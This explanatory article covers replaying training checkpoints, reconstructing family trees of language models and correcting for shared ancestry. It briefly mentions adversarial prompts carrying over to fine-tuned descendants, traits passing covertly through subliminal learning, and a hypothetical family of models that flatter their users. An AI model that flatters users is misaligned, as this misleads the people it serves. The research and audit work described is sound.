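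The later cells did not have a higher mutation rate in general. The mutation that restores the ability to use the sugar arabinose occurred at the same rate in the ancestor and in later cells that had produced citrate users, about 2.3 per 10 billion cells per generation.

So at least one earlier mutation had made citrate use more likely, but the replays could not show which one. Blount later sequenced 29 genomes and found that citrate use began when the bacteria duplicated a stretch of DNA, which put a silent gene for a citrate transporter under the control of a switch that works in oxygen. The enabling mutations were harder to find. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* identifies one in the gene *gltA*, which helped the cells grow on acetate and helped keep the first weak citrate users from dying out. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation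 in an E. coli evolution experiment*, still considered the full set of enabling events unknown.

Critics dispute how much the evolution of citrate use in Lenski's experiment supports Gould. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, acknowledge that none of the other populations has evolved citrate use since. But their laboratory had earlier obtained citrate users much faster by selecting for them directly. The long wait in Lenski's experiment therefore reflects the conditions in the flasks as well as the history of the cells. A replay of either evolution or a training run shows how likely an outcome is from a given starting point under given conditions.

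Researchers can also use the archive to test explanations of an extinction. The cells that could not use citrate coexisted with the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations and then died out. In *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) replayed that episode to investigate why.

### How to do a branch run

A simple experiment with branch runs has five steps.

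1. Define the outcome before starting, for example "the model scores above 80 per cent on this test at step 10,000".
2. Choose several restart steps, some before and some after the point at which the outcome seems to have been settled.
3. Change one thing. Shuffling the remaining data tests whether the outcome depended on the order in which the model saw it. Removing or editing a slice of data tests whether that slice helped to cause the outcome.
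4. Run several branches from every restart step, including some with nothing changed.
5. Count how many branches reach the outcome, and work out how far the true rate could be from the observed one.

The shuffled data should exclude examples used in training before the restart. Otherwise the branches differ from the original run both in the order of their data and in how often some examples are repeated.

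Suppose a Pythia model has gained some ability by step 10,000. A researcher restarts it from steps 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000, runs eight branches from each with newly shuffled data, and tests them all at step 10,000. The ability appears in 4 of the branches from step 1,000, 7 from step 3,000 and all 8 from step 5,000.

| Restart step | Branches with the ability | Lowest plausible true rate (one-sided 95% bound) |
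|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 of 8 | 19% |
| 3,000 | 7 of 8 | 53% |
| 5,000 | 8 of 8 | 69% |

It is tempting to read the last row as proof that the ability was certain by step 5,000. But if each branch has a probability $p$ of gaining the ability, all eight do so with probability $p^8$. The lowest rate that is still plausible is the one at which this would happen 5 per cent of the time:

$$p^8 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.69$$

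Nearly a third of all possible branches could therefore lack the ability. To show that at least 90 per cent have it, the researcher would need 29 successes out of 29. Strauss and Sadler used the same arithmetic to work out how far a fossil range might extend.

The counts can also be compared with one another. Between them, the branches from steps 1,000 and 5,000 failed four times, and all four failures came from step 1,000. If the restart step made no difference, this would happen with probability

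$$\binom{8}{4}\Big/\binom{16}{4} = \frac{70}{1820} \approx 0.04$$

This is fairly good evidence that the ability became more likely somewhere between the two steps. The difference between 7 and 8 successes is not meaningful, since a single failure had to fall in one group or the other. Another batch of branches from step 3,000 would help locate the change more than extra branches from either end.

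### Copies that share a past

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used restarts to study when a network's final state is settled. They trained image classifiers for $k$ steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with the images in different random orders and with different random alterations to them. They then mixed the parameters of the finished copies, $W_1$ and $W_2$, in various proportions $\alpha$ and measured the error $E$ of each mixture:

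$$\text{barrier} = \max_{\alpha}\,E\big(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha)W_2\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E(W_1) + E(W_2)\big)$$

If each copy misclassifies 8 per cent of images and the worst mixture misclassifies 30 per cent, the barrier is 22 percentage points. In the landscape picture of training, this means the copies have settled in valleys separated by a ridge. Frankle and colleagues treated a barrier below 2 points as no barrier.

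When the copies separated at step 0, a tiny network that reads handwritten digits had almost no barrier, but for all the larger networks the worst mixtures were no better than random guessing. The barrier vanished if the copies shared enough early training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the copies of one network had to share the first 1,000 steps and the copies of another the first 2,000, or about 1.5 and 3 per cent of training. On the much larger ImageNet collection, the copies of two other networks had to share the first 16 and 20 per cent.

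Copies that separate later also have less time to drift apart, which alone might explain the result. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments but trained every copy for the full number of steps after the split, and the barriers were the same. The citrate replays in flasks also gave every population about 3,700 generations, whichever generation it started from. But in the Pythia example, the branches from step 1,000 train for 9,000 more steps and those from step 5,000 for only 5,000, so the shorter time could explain part of the rise from 4 to 8.

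Two copies with no barrier between them can still make different predictions. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, 2026) measured such differences in small language models that predict text one byte at a time. They pooled the models' predictions by averaging the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, and defined the spread as the difference between the pooled prediction's loss and the models' average loss. The spread is zero if the models agree completely and grows as they disagree more.

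They branched the models after 1, 5, 25 or 125 bytes of training text per parameter, out of a total of 200, and gave each branch the remaining data in a different order. They compared the spread of these branches with the spread of models trained separately from step 0. The share of the spread that branching removes roughly follows

$$\text{share lost} \approx 0.857\,\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

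where $b/T$ is the fraction of training that the branches share. According to this formula, sharing the first 0.5 per cent of training removes about 8 per cent of the spread, sharing 12.5 per cent removes 34 per cent, and sharing half removes 63 per cent. The formula can't hold at the very end of a run, where it gives 86 per cent, although copies that share all of their training must agree completely.

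On this measure, branches steadily become more alike as they share more of their past, and no single step suddenly fixes the model's behaviour. Most outcomes should therefore become more predictable at later restart steps, even if nothing important happens between those steps. A researcher who claims that an ability was settled at a particular step needs to show that its success rate jumped there by more than this gradual trend would explain.

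### Changing a slice of the data

Shuffling can show that an outcome was settled by some step, but not which data settled it. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Rewriting History*, using the Allen Institute's 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models. They picked facts, such as the capital of France, that a model first got right at a certain checkpoint and continued to get right later. In the data that the model had seen just before that checkpoint, they replaced documents that mention both France and Paris with unrelated documents. They then retrained the model over that stretch five times for each version of the data, from the same optimiser state and with the same learning-rate schedule. The stretch was 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger.

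Without these documents, the models learned fewer of the chosen facts. But their accuracy was still 31 to 67 points higher than if they had always guessed the most common answer, so they must also have learned the facts from something else. Replacing every document that mentioned France or Paris stopped the learning completely, but those made up 17 to 44 per cent of the documents. Accuracy on other facts barely changed. Like the arabinose test, this suggests that the intervention affected the chosen outcome and not the model as a whole.

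The models learned some facts earlier when the researchers moved relevant documents from the next stretch of data into the current one. The researchers also edited pronouns in documents that mention stereotyped professions, as Biderman and colleagues had done near the end of the Pythia runs. In the larger model, restarting training from step 2,000 with these edits reduced gender bias after only 150 steps.

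Questions from school science exams and similar tests are harder to match to documents, since they may not name two things that can be searched for together. Nadkarni and colleagues therefore used search engines. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 90 to 48 per cent when they replaced the documents that a keyword search ranked highest, but only to 59 per cent when they replaced those chosen by a neural search engine. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 25 per cent, so neither search found everything that mattered.

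The branches with unchanged data were essential because repeated runs gave different results even with the same checkpoint, data and data order. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute this to noise from spreading the work over many processors. They had chosen exam questions that the model answered correctly at a particular checkpoint, but when they retrained the larger model on the original data, it got only 78 to 85 per cent of them right. Someone who compared an edited branch only with the original run would have blamed the edit for losses that happen without it.

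### New seeds and new branches

Training a model again from step 0 with a new seed, as in the new runs in *PolyPythias*, is replication. It shows how often a training recipe leads to an outcome, whereas branching shows how often a particular checkpoint does. In the citrate experiment, the replays from the ancestor came closest to replication, and they gave a baseline for judging the success of the later cells.

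The worked example needs such a baseline too. Half of the branches from step 1,000 gained the ability. If only one in ten runs from new seeds gained it by step 10,000, the first 1,000 steps of the original run probably made the ability more likely to appear. If half of the new runs gained it, the model at step 1,000 was no more likely to gain the ability than a model trained from a new seed.

Branching could help to explain the two outliers among the ten runs of the 410-million-parameter model in *PolyPythias*. The researchers sorted the checkpoints into five states by statistics of their parameters, such as their overall size. The two outliers departed from the usual sequence of states long before their test scores fell. Two failures in ten are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent, and they don't show whether the cause was in the starting parameters or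 the order of the data. If one of these runs were restarted eight times from a checkpoint before its departure, each time with a new data order, eight failures would suggest that the problem was already in the model. If most of the branches recovered, the original data order would be the more likely cause.

Replication also reveals little when every seed behaves alike. *PolyPythias* considers whether changes of state are connected to the formation of circuits such as induction heads. It warns that the early changes may occur at such similar steps in every run that comparing seeds would reveal nothing, and that interventions during training may be necessary.

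### What can go wrong

If a branch restarts without the saved optimiser state, Adam's bias correction makes the first update move nearly every parameter by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. An unchanged branch restarted in the same way is still a fair comparison for an edited branch, because both start with this effect, but it may not be a good guide to what the original run would have done.

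The learning rate also has to continue from where it was. If a branch restarts the schedule late in training, the rate first climbs back to its peak, and the large updates may undo what the model had learned. Resetting the schedule made no difference to Frankle and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, but they tested only two image classifiers and measured only the barrier. Shortening the schedule to save time would make the model settle earlier than in the original run, so a change in its ability might come from the schedule instead of the edited data.

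Researchers run too few branches mainly because of the compute required. The 24 branches in the worked example take 168,000 steps in total, slightly more than one full Pythia run. Running them all to the end of training would take as much compute as 23 full runs. Even eight branches run from the middle of training to the end take as much as four full runs, which is more than most people who study large models have available. *PolyPythias* limited its new seeds to models of up to 410 million parameters for this reason.

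Nadkarni and colleagues kept their branches short, which made experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model practical. However, a test after 150 steps can't show whether the effect lasts. A model that misses a fact because the documents containing it were removed might learn it a few thousand steps later from other documents. Training a few of the edited and unchanged branches for much longer would show whether the gap closes, and would take much less compute than extending them all.

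## Building a family tree of models

A researcher who starts several branches from one checkpoint knows how they are related. But published models come from thousands of developers, and outsiders can tell which model descends from which only if the developers recorded it or the models contain enough evidence to infer it.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) gives practical reasons for tracing a model's ancestry. A base model's licence may bind its grandchildren as well as its children. Descendants can also inherit weaknesses. Adversarial prompts (inputs designed to make a model misbehave) developed on a base model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed on unrelated models. Fine-tuning doesn't pass a child's weaknesses back to its parent, so an auditor needs to know which of two related models descends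 from the other.

### The descent that developers record

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public model collection. Developers who upload a fine-tuned model there can tag its parent, and these tags link the models into trees. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models in five generations. Granite's 18 children were five fine-tuned models and 13 quantised copies, whose parameters had been rounded to a coarser number format. Only two of the 18 had descendants. Some other lineages are nearly 40 generations deep.

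Laufer and colleagues measured "genetic similarity" by comparing the models' metadata, the short Hugging Face record that lists a model's licence, languages, task and other tags. They counted the terms in each record, gave rare terms more weight, and scored each pair's similarity from 0 (no terms in common) to 1. They used only fine-tuning links for this analysis. Models from the same family were much more alike than random pairs, as one would expect, but siblings (models fine-tuned from the same parent) were more alike than parent and child.

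Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern, with children more like their parents than their siblings. Suppose that each child changes any given tag with probability $m$, and that two siblings never make the same change. A child then shares a fraction $1-m$ of its tags with its parent but only $(1-m)^2$ with a sibling. With $m = 0.2$, these shares are 80 and 64 per cent. Now suppose instead that all children that change a given tag change it to the same new value. Siblings then also agree on tags that both have changed, so they share $(1-m)^2 + m^2$ of their tags. This exceeds $1-m$ only if $m$ is more than one half. In this simple model, siblings can be more alike than parent and child only if changes are both very common and in the same direction. Laufer and colleagues similarly conclude that mutation among models is fast and directed.

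They also found that individual traits tended to change in a consistent direction from parent to child. Licences changed on about 15 per cent of the links, and the 20 most common licences could be ranked so that 84 per cent of the changes ran the same way. Commercial and restrictive licences, such as the one for Google's Gemma models, tended to be replaced by permissive ones, sometimes apparently against the parent's terms. Lists of supported languages shrank towards English. Model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, were on average about half as long for children as for parents, and about 30 per cent of derived models had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated".

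A change rate of 15 per cent is far below one half, so licences probably don't explain why siblings are so alike, unless the changes are concentrated in families with many siblings. Some of the resemblance may come from the tags that record descent. A model's children all carry a tag naming it, but the model itself does not, so including this tag in a comparison makes siblings look more alike. Model cards produced the same overall pattern as metadata, but two cards written from one template will resemble each other even if the models behave differently.

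The study is therefore useful for showing how developers label and reuse models, but it doesn't measure what the models inherited. A developer can change a model's licence tag and its parameters independently. The records are also incomplete, since they include only the links that developers logged. Laufer and colleagues treated differently sized models from one series, such as Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters, as founders of separate families.

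### Inferring descent from what models write

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) infers relationships between models from their behaviour, using a method from population genetics. Geneticists can describe a population by how common each allele, or variant, of each gene is. *PhyloLM* treats a model as a population, a context (the start of a text) as a gene, and the possible next tokens as alleles. If a model continues "I" with "like" 60 per cent of the time, the allele "like" has a frequency of 0.6 at the gene "I".

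The similarity of two models is

$$S = \frac{\sum_g \sum_a P_1(a \mid g)\,P_2(a \mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_g \sum_a P_1(a \mid g)^2 \;\cdot\; \sum_g \sum_a P_2(a \mid g)^2}}$$

where $P_1(a \mid g)$ is the probability that model 1 gives token $a$ after context $g$. Two models with identical probabilities have $S = 1$, and two that never choose the same token have $S = 0$. The distance between them is $D = -\log S$.

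Suppose that there are two contexts, each with two possible tokens. Model 1 gives them probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) after the first context and (1, 0) after the second. Model 2 gives (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4). The top of the fraction is

$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.4 = 1.1$$

The squares add up to 1.68 for model 1 and 1.02 for model 2, so $S = 1.1/\sqrt{1.68 \times 1.02} \approx 0.84$ and $D \approx 0.17$.

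Yax and colleagues estimate the probabilities by sampling many continuations from each model. They chose 128 contexts with 32 samples each, or 4,096 short queries per model, which takes about a tenth of the tokens of MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. With too few samples, every model looks different from every other. If two exact copies of a model chose evenly between two tokens after every context, one sample per context would make them match only about half the time, giving $S = 0.5$. With 32 samples, $S$ would be about 0.97.

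The contexts should also produce some disagreement between models, but not too much. Nearly every model would continue "May the force be with" in the same way, so that context would be useless, as would one that every model continued differently. Yax and colleagues cut off lines of mathematics and computer code between the 20th and the 100th character, hoping for a moderate amount of disagreement. They compared the first four characters of the continuations when models had different vocabularies, because those models split words into tokens differently.

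#### From distances to a tree

Yax and colleagues turn the distances into a tree by neighbour joining, a method biologists have used since 1987. Simply pairing up the two closest models can go wrong. Suppose A and B descend from one base model and C and D from another, and B and D were fine-tuned much more than A and C. Their distances might be as follows.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
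| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

A and C are the closest pair, although they come from different families. Neighbour joining allows for how far each model is from all the others. With $n$ models, it calculates

$$Q(i,j) = (n-2)\,D(i,j) - \sum_k D(i,k) - \sum_k D(j,k)$$

and joins a pair with the lowest value. The rows for A and C add up to 1.4, and those for B and D to 2.0. A and B therefore have $Q = 2 \times 0.5 - 1.4 - 2.0 = -2.4$, and so do C and D. Every other pair, including A and C, has $-2.2$, so the method joins true siblings. It then replaces the pair with a single point that stands for their ancestor, recalculates the distances and repeats the procedure until one tree connects all the models.

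Yax and colleagues applied PhyloLM to five descendants of Mistral-7B whose developers had published the models' history. The tree for the mathematics contexts had the correct branching structure. They then ran PhyloLM on 111 open models and 45 closed ones, such as OpenAI's, and it mostly grouped the models into their known families.

#### Why the tree has no root

Neighbour joining shows which models are closely related, but not where the tree begins. The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which came first. In the example with four models, the root could be on any of the five branches without changing any of the distances.

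Biologists usually root a tree by adding an outgroup, a species known to have split off earlier. The root must then lie on the branch that connects the outgroup to the rest. Another method puts the root halfway along the longest path in the tree, which works if all the lineages changed at about the same speed, but fine-tuned models don't. Suppose that one child is 0.1 away from its parent, another is 0.5 away, and the two children are 0.6 apart. The midpoint is 0.3 from each child, so the method would put the root 0.2 away from the parent, on the branch to the heavily trained child. When Yax and colleagues repeated their Mistral test with code contexts, the tree had the right shape but the root was in the wrong place, and they drew their other trees without a root.

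#### Living ancestors

Neighbour joining also assumes that all the species studied are at the tips of branches and that their ancestors are extinct. Mistral-7B is the parent of the chat models Zephyr and OpenChat 3.5, but it is still available, and PhyloLM draws it at the tip of its own branch as if it were their sibling. If the measurements were perfect, that branch would have zero length, which would identify Mistral-7B as the ancestor. In practice, measurement error makes it hard to distinguish an ancestor from a model that differs slightly from it.

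Surviving ancestors make a trait easier to explain, however. Biologists have to infer from fossils and living species whether the common ancestor of whales and hippos lived in water. They can rarely test an ancestor directly, though Lenski's frozen bacteria are an exception. Someone who notices a habit that Zephyr and OpenChat 3.5 share can test their base model, Mistral-7B, for it. If Mistral-7B has the habit, the two chat models probably inherited it. If it doesn't, the habit arose after the lineages separated. This works only if the parent is public, and for many chat models the immediate parent is a checkpoint the company never released.

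#### Comparing whole answers

In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare models by their complete answers instead of single tokens. They gave 600 prompts to each of 305 models from 153 organisations. A separate embedding model converted each answer into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. They joined each model's lists end to end and compressed the result with a random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between lists. They call this shorter list the model's DNA.

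The name is a little misleading, because a child model inherits parameters, not this list. The list summarises behaviour, which makes it closer to a phenotype. Wu and colleagues show that it still carries information about descent. They trained a classifier to distinguish 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face lists as related from 83 random pairs. Their method was right for 92 to 93 per cent of the test pairs, depending on the embedding model. PhyloLM's distances gave 74 per cent, and assuming that models from the same organisation are related gave 59 per cent. Each test set had only about 33 pairs, so the small differences between embedding models mean little, but the gap to PhyloLM is large.

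The method can also fill gaps in the records. The developers of the chat model Vicuna and of Microsoft's Orca 2 wrote in their model cards that they had fine-tuned Llama, but didn't specify which version. On a map of the 305 models, Vicuna lay among the base versions of Llama and Orca 2 among the chat versions. These positions are plausible clues to which versions were used, and a developer could confirm them.

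Wu and colleagues take the longer branches of the Qwen and Gemma families in their tree as a sign that these families evolve faster than Llama. Biologists can sometimes estimate time from genetic distance because certain mutations accumulate at a fairly steady rate. But another experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that their distance measure doesn't grow steadily with training. When they fine-tuned a Llama 3 chat model on mathematical problems, ten examples moved it a distance of 0.69 from its parent, and 10,000 examples moved it only 0.80. Most of the distance came from the first few steps of training, so a long branch could represent a great deal of development or several brief rounds of fine-tuning.

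### Finding the direction of descent

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) presents MoTHer, a method that works directly on the parameters. Fine-tuning usually moves a model's parameters only a short distance from its parent's, so a small distance between two models' parameters is good evidence that they are closely related. Ogawa and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea on 25 small family trees they had made. Linking models by the distance between their parameter updates recovered every parent–child link in every tree, but did not show which model in each pair was the parent.

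The distance between two models can't show on its own which is the parent. Suppose model M is a distance of 1 from both X and Y, which are about 1.4 apart. The distances would be the same whether M was the parent of both, the child of X and parent of Y, or the child of Y and parent of X. MoTHer chooses between these histories using kurtosis, a statistic that measures how many of the parameters have extreme values. It assumes that training shifts kurtosis in a predictable direction.

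Once it has distances and directions, MoTHer looks for the tree with the smallest total distance, where every model except the root has exactly one parent. A standard algorithm starts by linking each model to its closest parent. If this produces a loop, in which some models are one another's ancestors, the algorithm treats the loop as a single model, finds the best link into it from outside, and removes the link in the loop that the new one replaces. This method would join unrelated models into one false tree, so MoTHer first sorts the models into clusters and builds a tree for each.

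#### Descent without access to the parameters

Many companies let customers use a model without giving them its parameters. Ogawa and colleagues' method, TRACE-Edge, needs only the probabilities that each model gives to chosen texts. Fine-tuning a model raises the probability it gives to the fine-tuning examples, and the model's children keep part of that increase.

For every task $\tau$ that might have been used for fine-tuning, Ogawa and colleagues calculate $\delta_\tau(f \to m)$, the average gain in log-probability per token when one moves from model $f$ to model $m$. If $f$ is the parent of $m$, exactly one task should show a large gain and the others should show almost no change. The score for "$f$ is the parent of $m$" is therefore

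$$s(f \to m) = \delta_{(1)} - \max\big(\delta_{(2)},\, |\delta_{\min}|\big)$$

where $\delta_{(1)}$ and $\delta_{(2)}$ are the two largest values and $\delta_{\min}$ is the smallest.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on mathematics to make G, then fine-tunes G on translation to make C. The gains over the base model might look like this.

| Model | Mathematics | Translation | Summaries |
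|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

From G to C, translation rises by 0.3 and mathematics falls by 0.1, so the score is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. From the base model to C, both tasks rise, and the score is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. From C to G, the wrong direction, the score is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. G is therefore the best candidate for C's parent. TRACE-Edge then chooses the tree with the highest total score.

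With the actual training examples, TRACE-Edge identified the right parent for 74 per cent of models. Most of the trees had seven models, so a random guess would be right about 17 per cent of the time. Guessing that every model descends directly from the root is a better baseline, and it scored 32 per cent. With new examples of the same tasks, TRACE-Edge's accuracy fell to 56 per cent, and on the trees that started from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 it was 23 per cent, below the baseline. TRACE-Set, a related method from the same study, scored 84 per cent with the training examples but 50 per cent without them. The models had apparently inherited a close fit to particular examples more than general skill at a task, and an outsider rarely has those examples.

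The test was also easier than real cases. Ogawa and colleagues gave their method the identity of the root model and the tasks the developers might have used. Every model in the family was included, and each had one parent.

### Models with more than one source

Merged models don't fit into a tree in which every model has one parent. Biologists have the same difficulty with hybrids and with bacteria that pick up genes from unrelated species, and they often draw these cases as networks with branches that rejoin. Laufer and colleagues left merged models out of their comparison of relatives to keep a true tree. They found merges much rarer than other kinds of descent, but warn that if merging becomes common, nearly all the models on Hugging Face could end up in one connected network.

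A method that allows each model only one parent will miss one parent of a merged model, and may also mistake the merged model for an ancestor. Suppose that X and Y are each a distance of 1 from their base model, in directions at right angles to each other, and someone averages their parameters to make M. M is then about 0.71 from X, Y and the base, which is closer than any of those three are to one another, so the shortest tree connecting the four models puts M in the middle. Unless other evidence shows which models came first, M will look like the ancestor of the other three, even though it was made last.

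#### Merging with contemporaries and with ancestors

Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, treats fine-tuning from one parent as asexual reproduction and merging as sexual recombination, which combines genes from two parents. In one experiment, he trained three specialists from the same small Qwen model. None averaged more than 59 per cent on a mixed test, while a merged model reached 65 per cent. This resembles a known benefit of sex, which can bring together in one descendant useful variants that arose in different individuals.

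Repeated merging was much less successful. Gilestro started three lineages from one Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained each on a new skill in each of six generations. The skills included answering science questions and working out what a pronoun refers to, and each lineage learned them in a different order. He compared several merging rules and measured average accuracy on all six skills at the end.

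| Rule | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if the result does better than the unmerged parent | 0.79 |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Always merge with a model from another lineage | 0.27 |

Gilestro compares the stored ancestor to a seed bank, the dormant seeds in the soil from which a plant population can recover older variants. The ancestor was a much better merging partner than a contemporary, because nothing it had learned conflicted with what its descendant had learned. Two contemporaries might have learned to answer the same sort of question differently, with "yes" or "no" in one lineage and "1" or "2" in the other, and their average can't follow both conventions. Compulsory merging with either partner still did worse than no merging.

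Conflicting answer formats don't fully explain the collapse. When Gilestro moved the two skills that had them to earlier or later generations, the collapse didn't move with them. He used three training seeds and one base model, so the ranking of the rules may not hold elsewhere.

Closeness on a family tree is also a poor guide to whether a merge will work. Gilestro tested 39 pairs of specialists. The more often two parents gave different answers to the same questions, the more performance the merged model tended to lose, with a rank correlation of 0.45. The distance between the parents' parameter updates had no detectable relationship with that drop. In a separate test, training two specialists for up to 12 times longer on unrelated tasks made them merge better. This differs from the usual picture of species, which drift apart until they can no longer interbreed.

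#### Descent through data

Distillation gives a model (the student) a second kind of parent, the teacher whose outputs it learns from. For example, developers have distilled DeepSeek models into Qwen models. On Wu and colleagues' map, these students lay close to the Qwen models, even though the method compared only the models' outputs. Someone relying on the map would find the source of a student's parameters but could easily miss its teacher.

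Two models can also resemble each other because they learned from the same text. On the PhyloLM tree, the OPT, Pythia and Falcon families are partly mixed together. Meta trained OPT from scratch, and neither Pythia nor Falcon descends from it, but OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were all trained on versions of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. The tree shows this resemblance as shared ancestry, although it is closer to what biologists call convergence.

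The web now contains a lot of text written by models, so each generation learns partly from the one before, even when no developer intended it. Gilestro uses a model of genetic drift to describe what happens when a model learns only from its predecessor's output. Drift is the random loss of variants in a finite population, without selection. In his simulation, knowledge consists of 1,000 items with different frequencies, and each child learns from a random sample of 200 items that its parent produces. An item with a frequency of one in 1,000 will be missing from the sample with probability $0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$, and once it is lost, the lineage can't get it back from its own output.

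Real data works like immigration in this simulation. Diversity is the probability that two randomly chosen items differ. If each generation also receives $m$ real samples, and they are a small part of the total, diversity settles at roughly

$$\frac{2m}{2m+1}$$

of the level in the real data. One real sample per generation keeps about two thirds of the diversity, and ten keep 95 per cent, whether the rest of the training set has 200 samples or two million. Conservation biologists have a similar rule, that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population from losing its diversity.

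The rule concerns overall diversity, which depends mostly on common items, so keeping rare items can take many more real samples. For an item with a frequency of one in 10,000 to have a 63 per cent chance of appearing among the real samples, each generation needs about 10,000 of them. Trained networks also copy imperfectly. An image generator that Gilestro retrained on its own drawings of digits went from 30 kinds of digit to one in 15 generations, and needed about 10 per cent real data to keep all 30, roughly twice what the simulation required. Networks that generate sequences lost variety more slowly than they would through drift alone.

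So a base model with no recorded parent may still have learned from earlier models through its training data. A complete family tree would have to list each model's training text as well as its starting parameters, but developers often don't know which of that text came from a model.

#### Traits that pass between relatives

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a stranger route, which they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a second model on the rest. When they asked the second model for its favourite animal, it chose cats far more often than before. The trait generally passed only between models that shared a base model.

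Later work shows that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment mainly on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a smaller Gemma model. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each original matrix of parameters $W_0$ unchanged and adds a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, and $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose size depends on the rank $r$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

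Without fine-tuning, the Qwen model's answers mentioned wolves about 9 per cent of the time. After fine-tuning on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them 1 per cent of the time at rank 2, 50 per cent at rank 32 and 10 per cent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. At rank 32, a student trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves only 13 per cent of the time when tested without it.

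These results limit the claim but don't refute it. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service fine-tunes models, so nobody outside the company can check whether LoRA explains the effect there too.

If two sibling models share a trait that their parent lacks, the usual conclusion is that the trait arose twice. But if one sibling was trained on text that the other wrote, the trait may have arisen once and passed between them through subliminal learning, which reading the text would not reveal. A researcher who suspects this can fine-tune a fresh copy of the parent on the same text, with the same method and settings, and see whether the trait appears again.

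## Comparing related models without double counting

A researcher who knows roughly how a set of models is related can study what a training choice tends to produce. Suppose ten fine-tuned models all flatter their users, and their developers all used the same kind of preference optimisation. If the ten started from one base model, they may have inherited the tendency from it, as related species can inherit large testes from a common ancestor.

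Standard statistical tests assume that data points are independent, but species that share an ancestor are not, as the biologist Joseph Felsenstein explained in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985). In his worst case, 40 species descend from two ancestors, 20 from each. Two traits vary at random within each group, but the ancestors happened to differ in both. A plot of the 40 species shows two separate clouds, and a standard test finds a strong correlation between the traits, although nearly all the evidence for it comes from one difference between the two ancestors.

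*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, quotes a formula from survey research for how much such overlap costs. If a family has $n$ members and the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$, an average over the family is about as precise as an average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+\rho(n-1)}$$

independent models. With $\rho = 0.8$, ten fine-tuned models are worth about 1.2. Real families can be much larger. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), a study of how lineage helps to predict performance, lists 143 models in the family of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Even if $\rho$ were only 0.5, they would be worth about two independent models, and adding thousands more would never raise the figure above two.

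### Galton's problem

Anthropologists faced this difficulty long before Felsenstein. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies, and Francis Galton asked how many had developed their customs independently, since some might have inherited them from a common ancestor or copied them from neighbours. Researchers still call this difficulty Galton's problem.

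Linguists face the double-counting problem whenever they compare languages. *Computational Typology* examines two claims. The first is that languages with more speakers have more distinct sounds. The second is that languages that use prefixes tend to put words like "in" before the noun, while languages that use suffixes tend to put them after it. The analysis first treats every language as independent, then separates differences between language families from changes along the branches of a family tree.

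| Correlation | Speakers and sounds (1,182 languages) | Prefixes and prepositions (422 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| All languages treated as independent | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Between families | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Between changes along the branches | −0.04 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.02) | 0.35 (0.07 to 0.62) |

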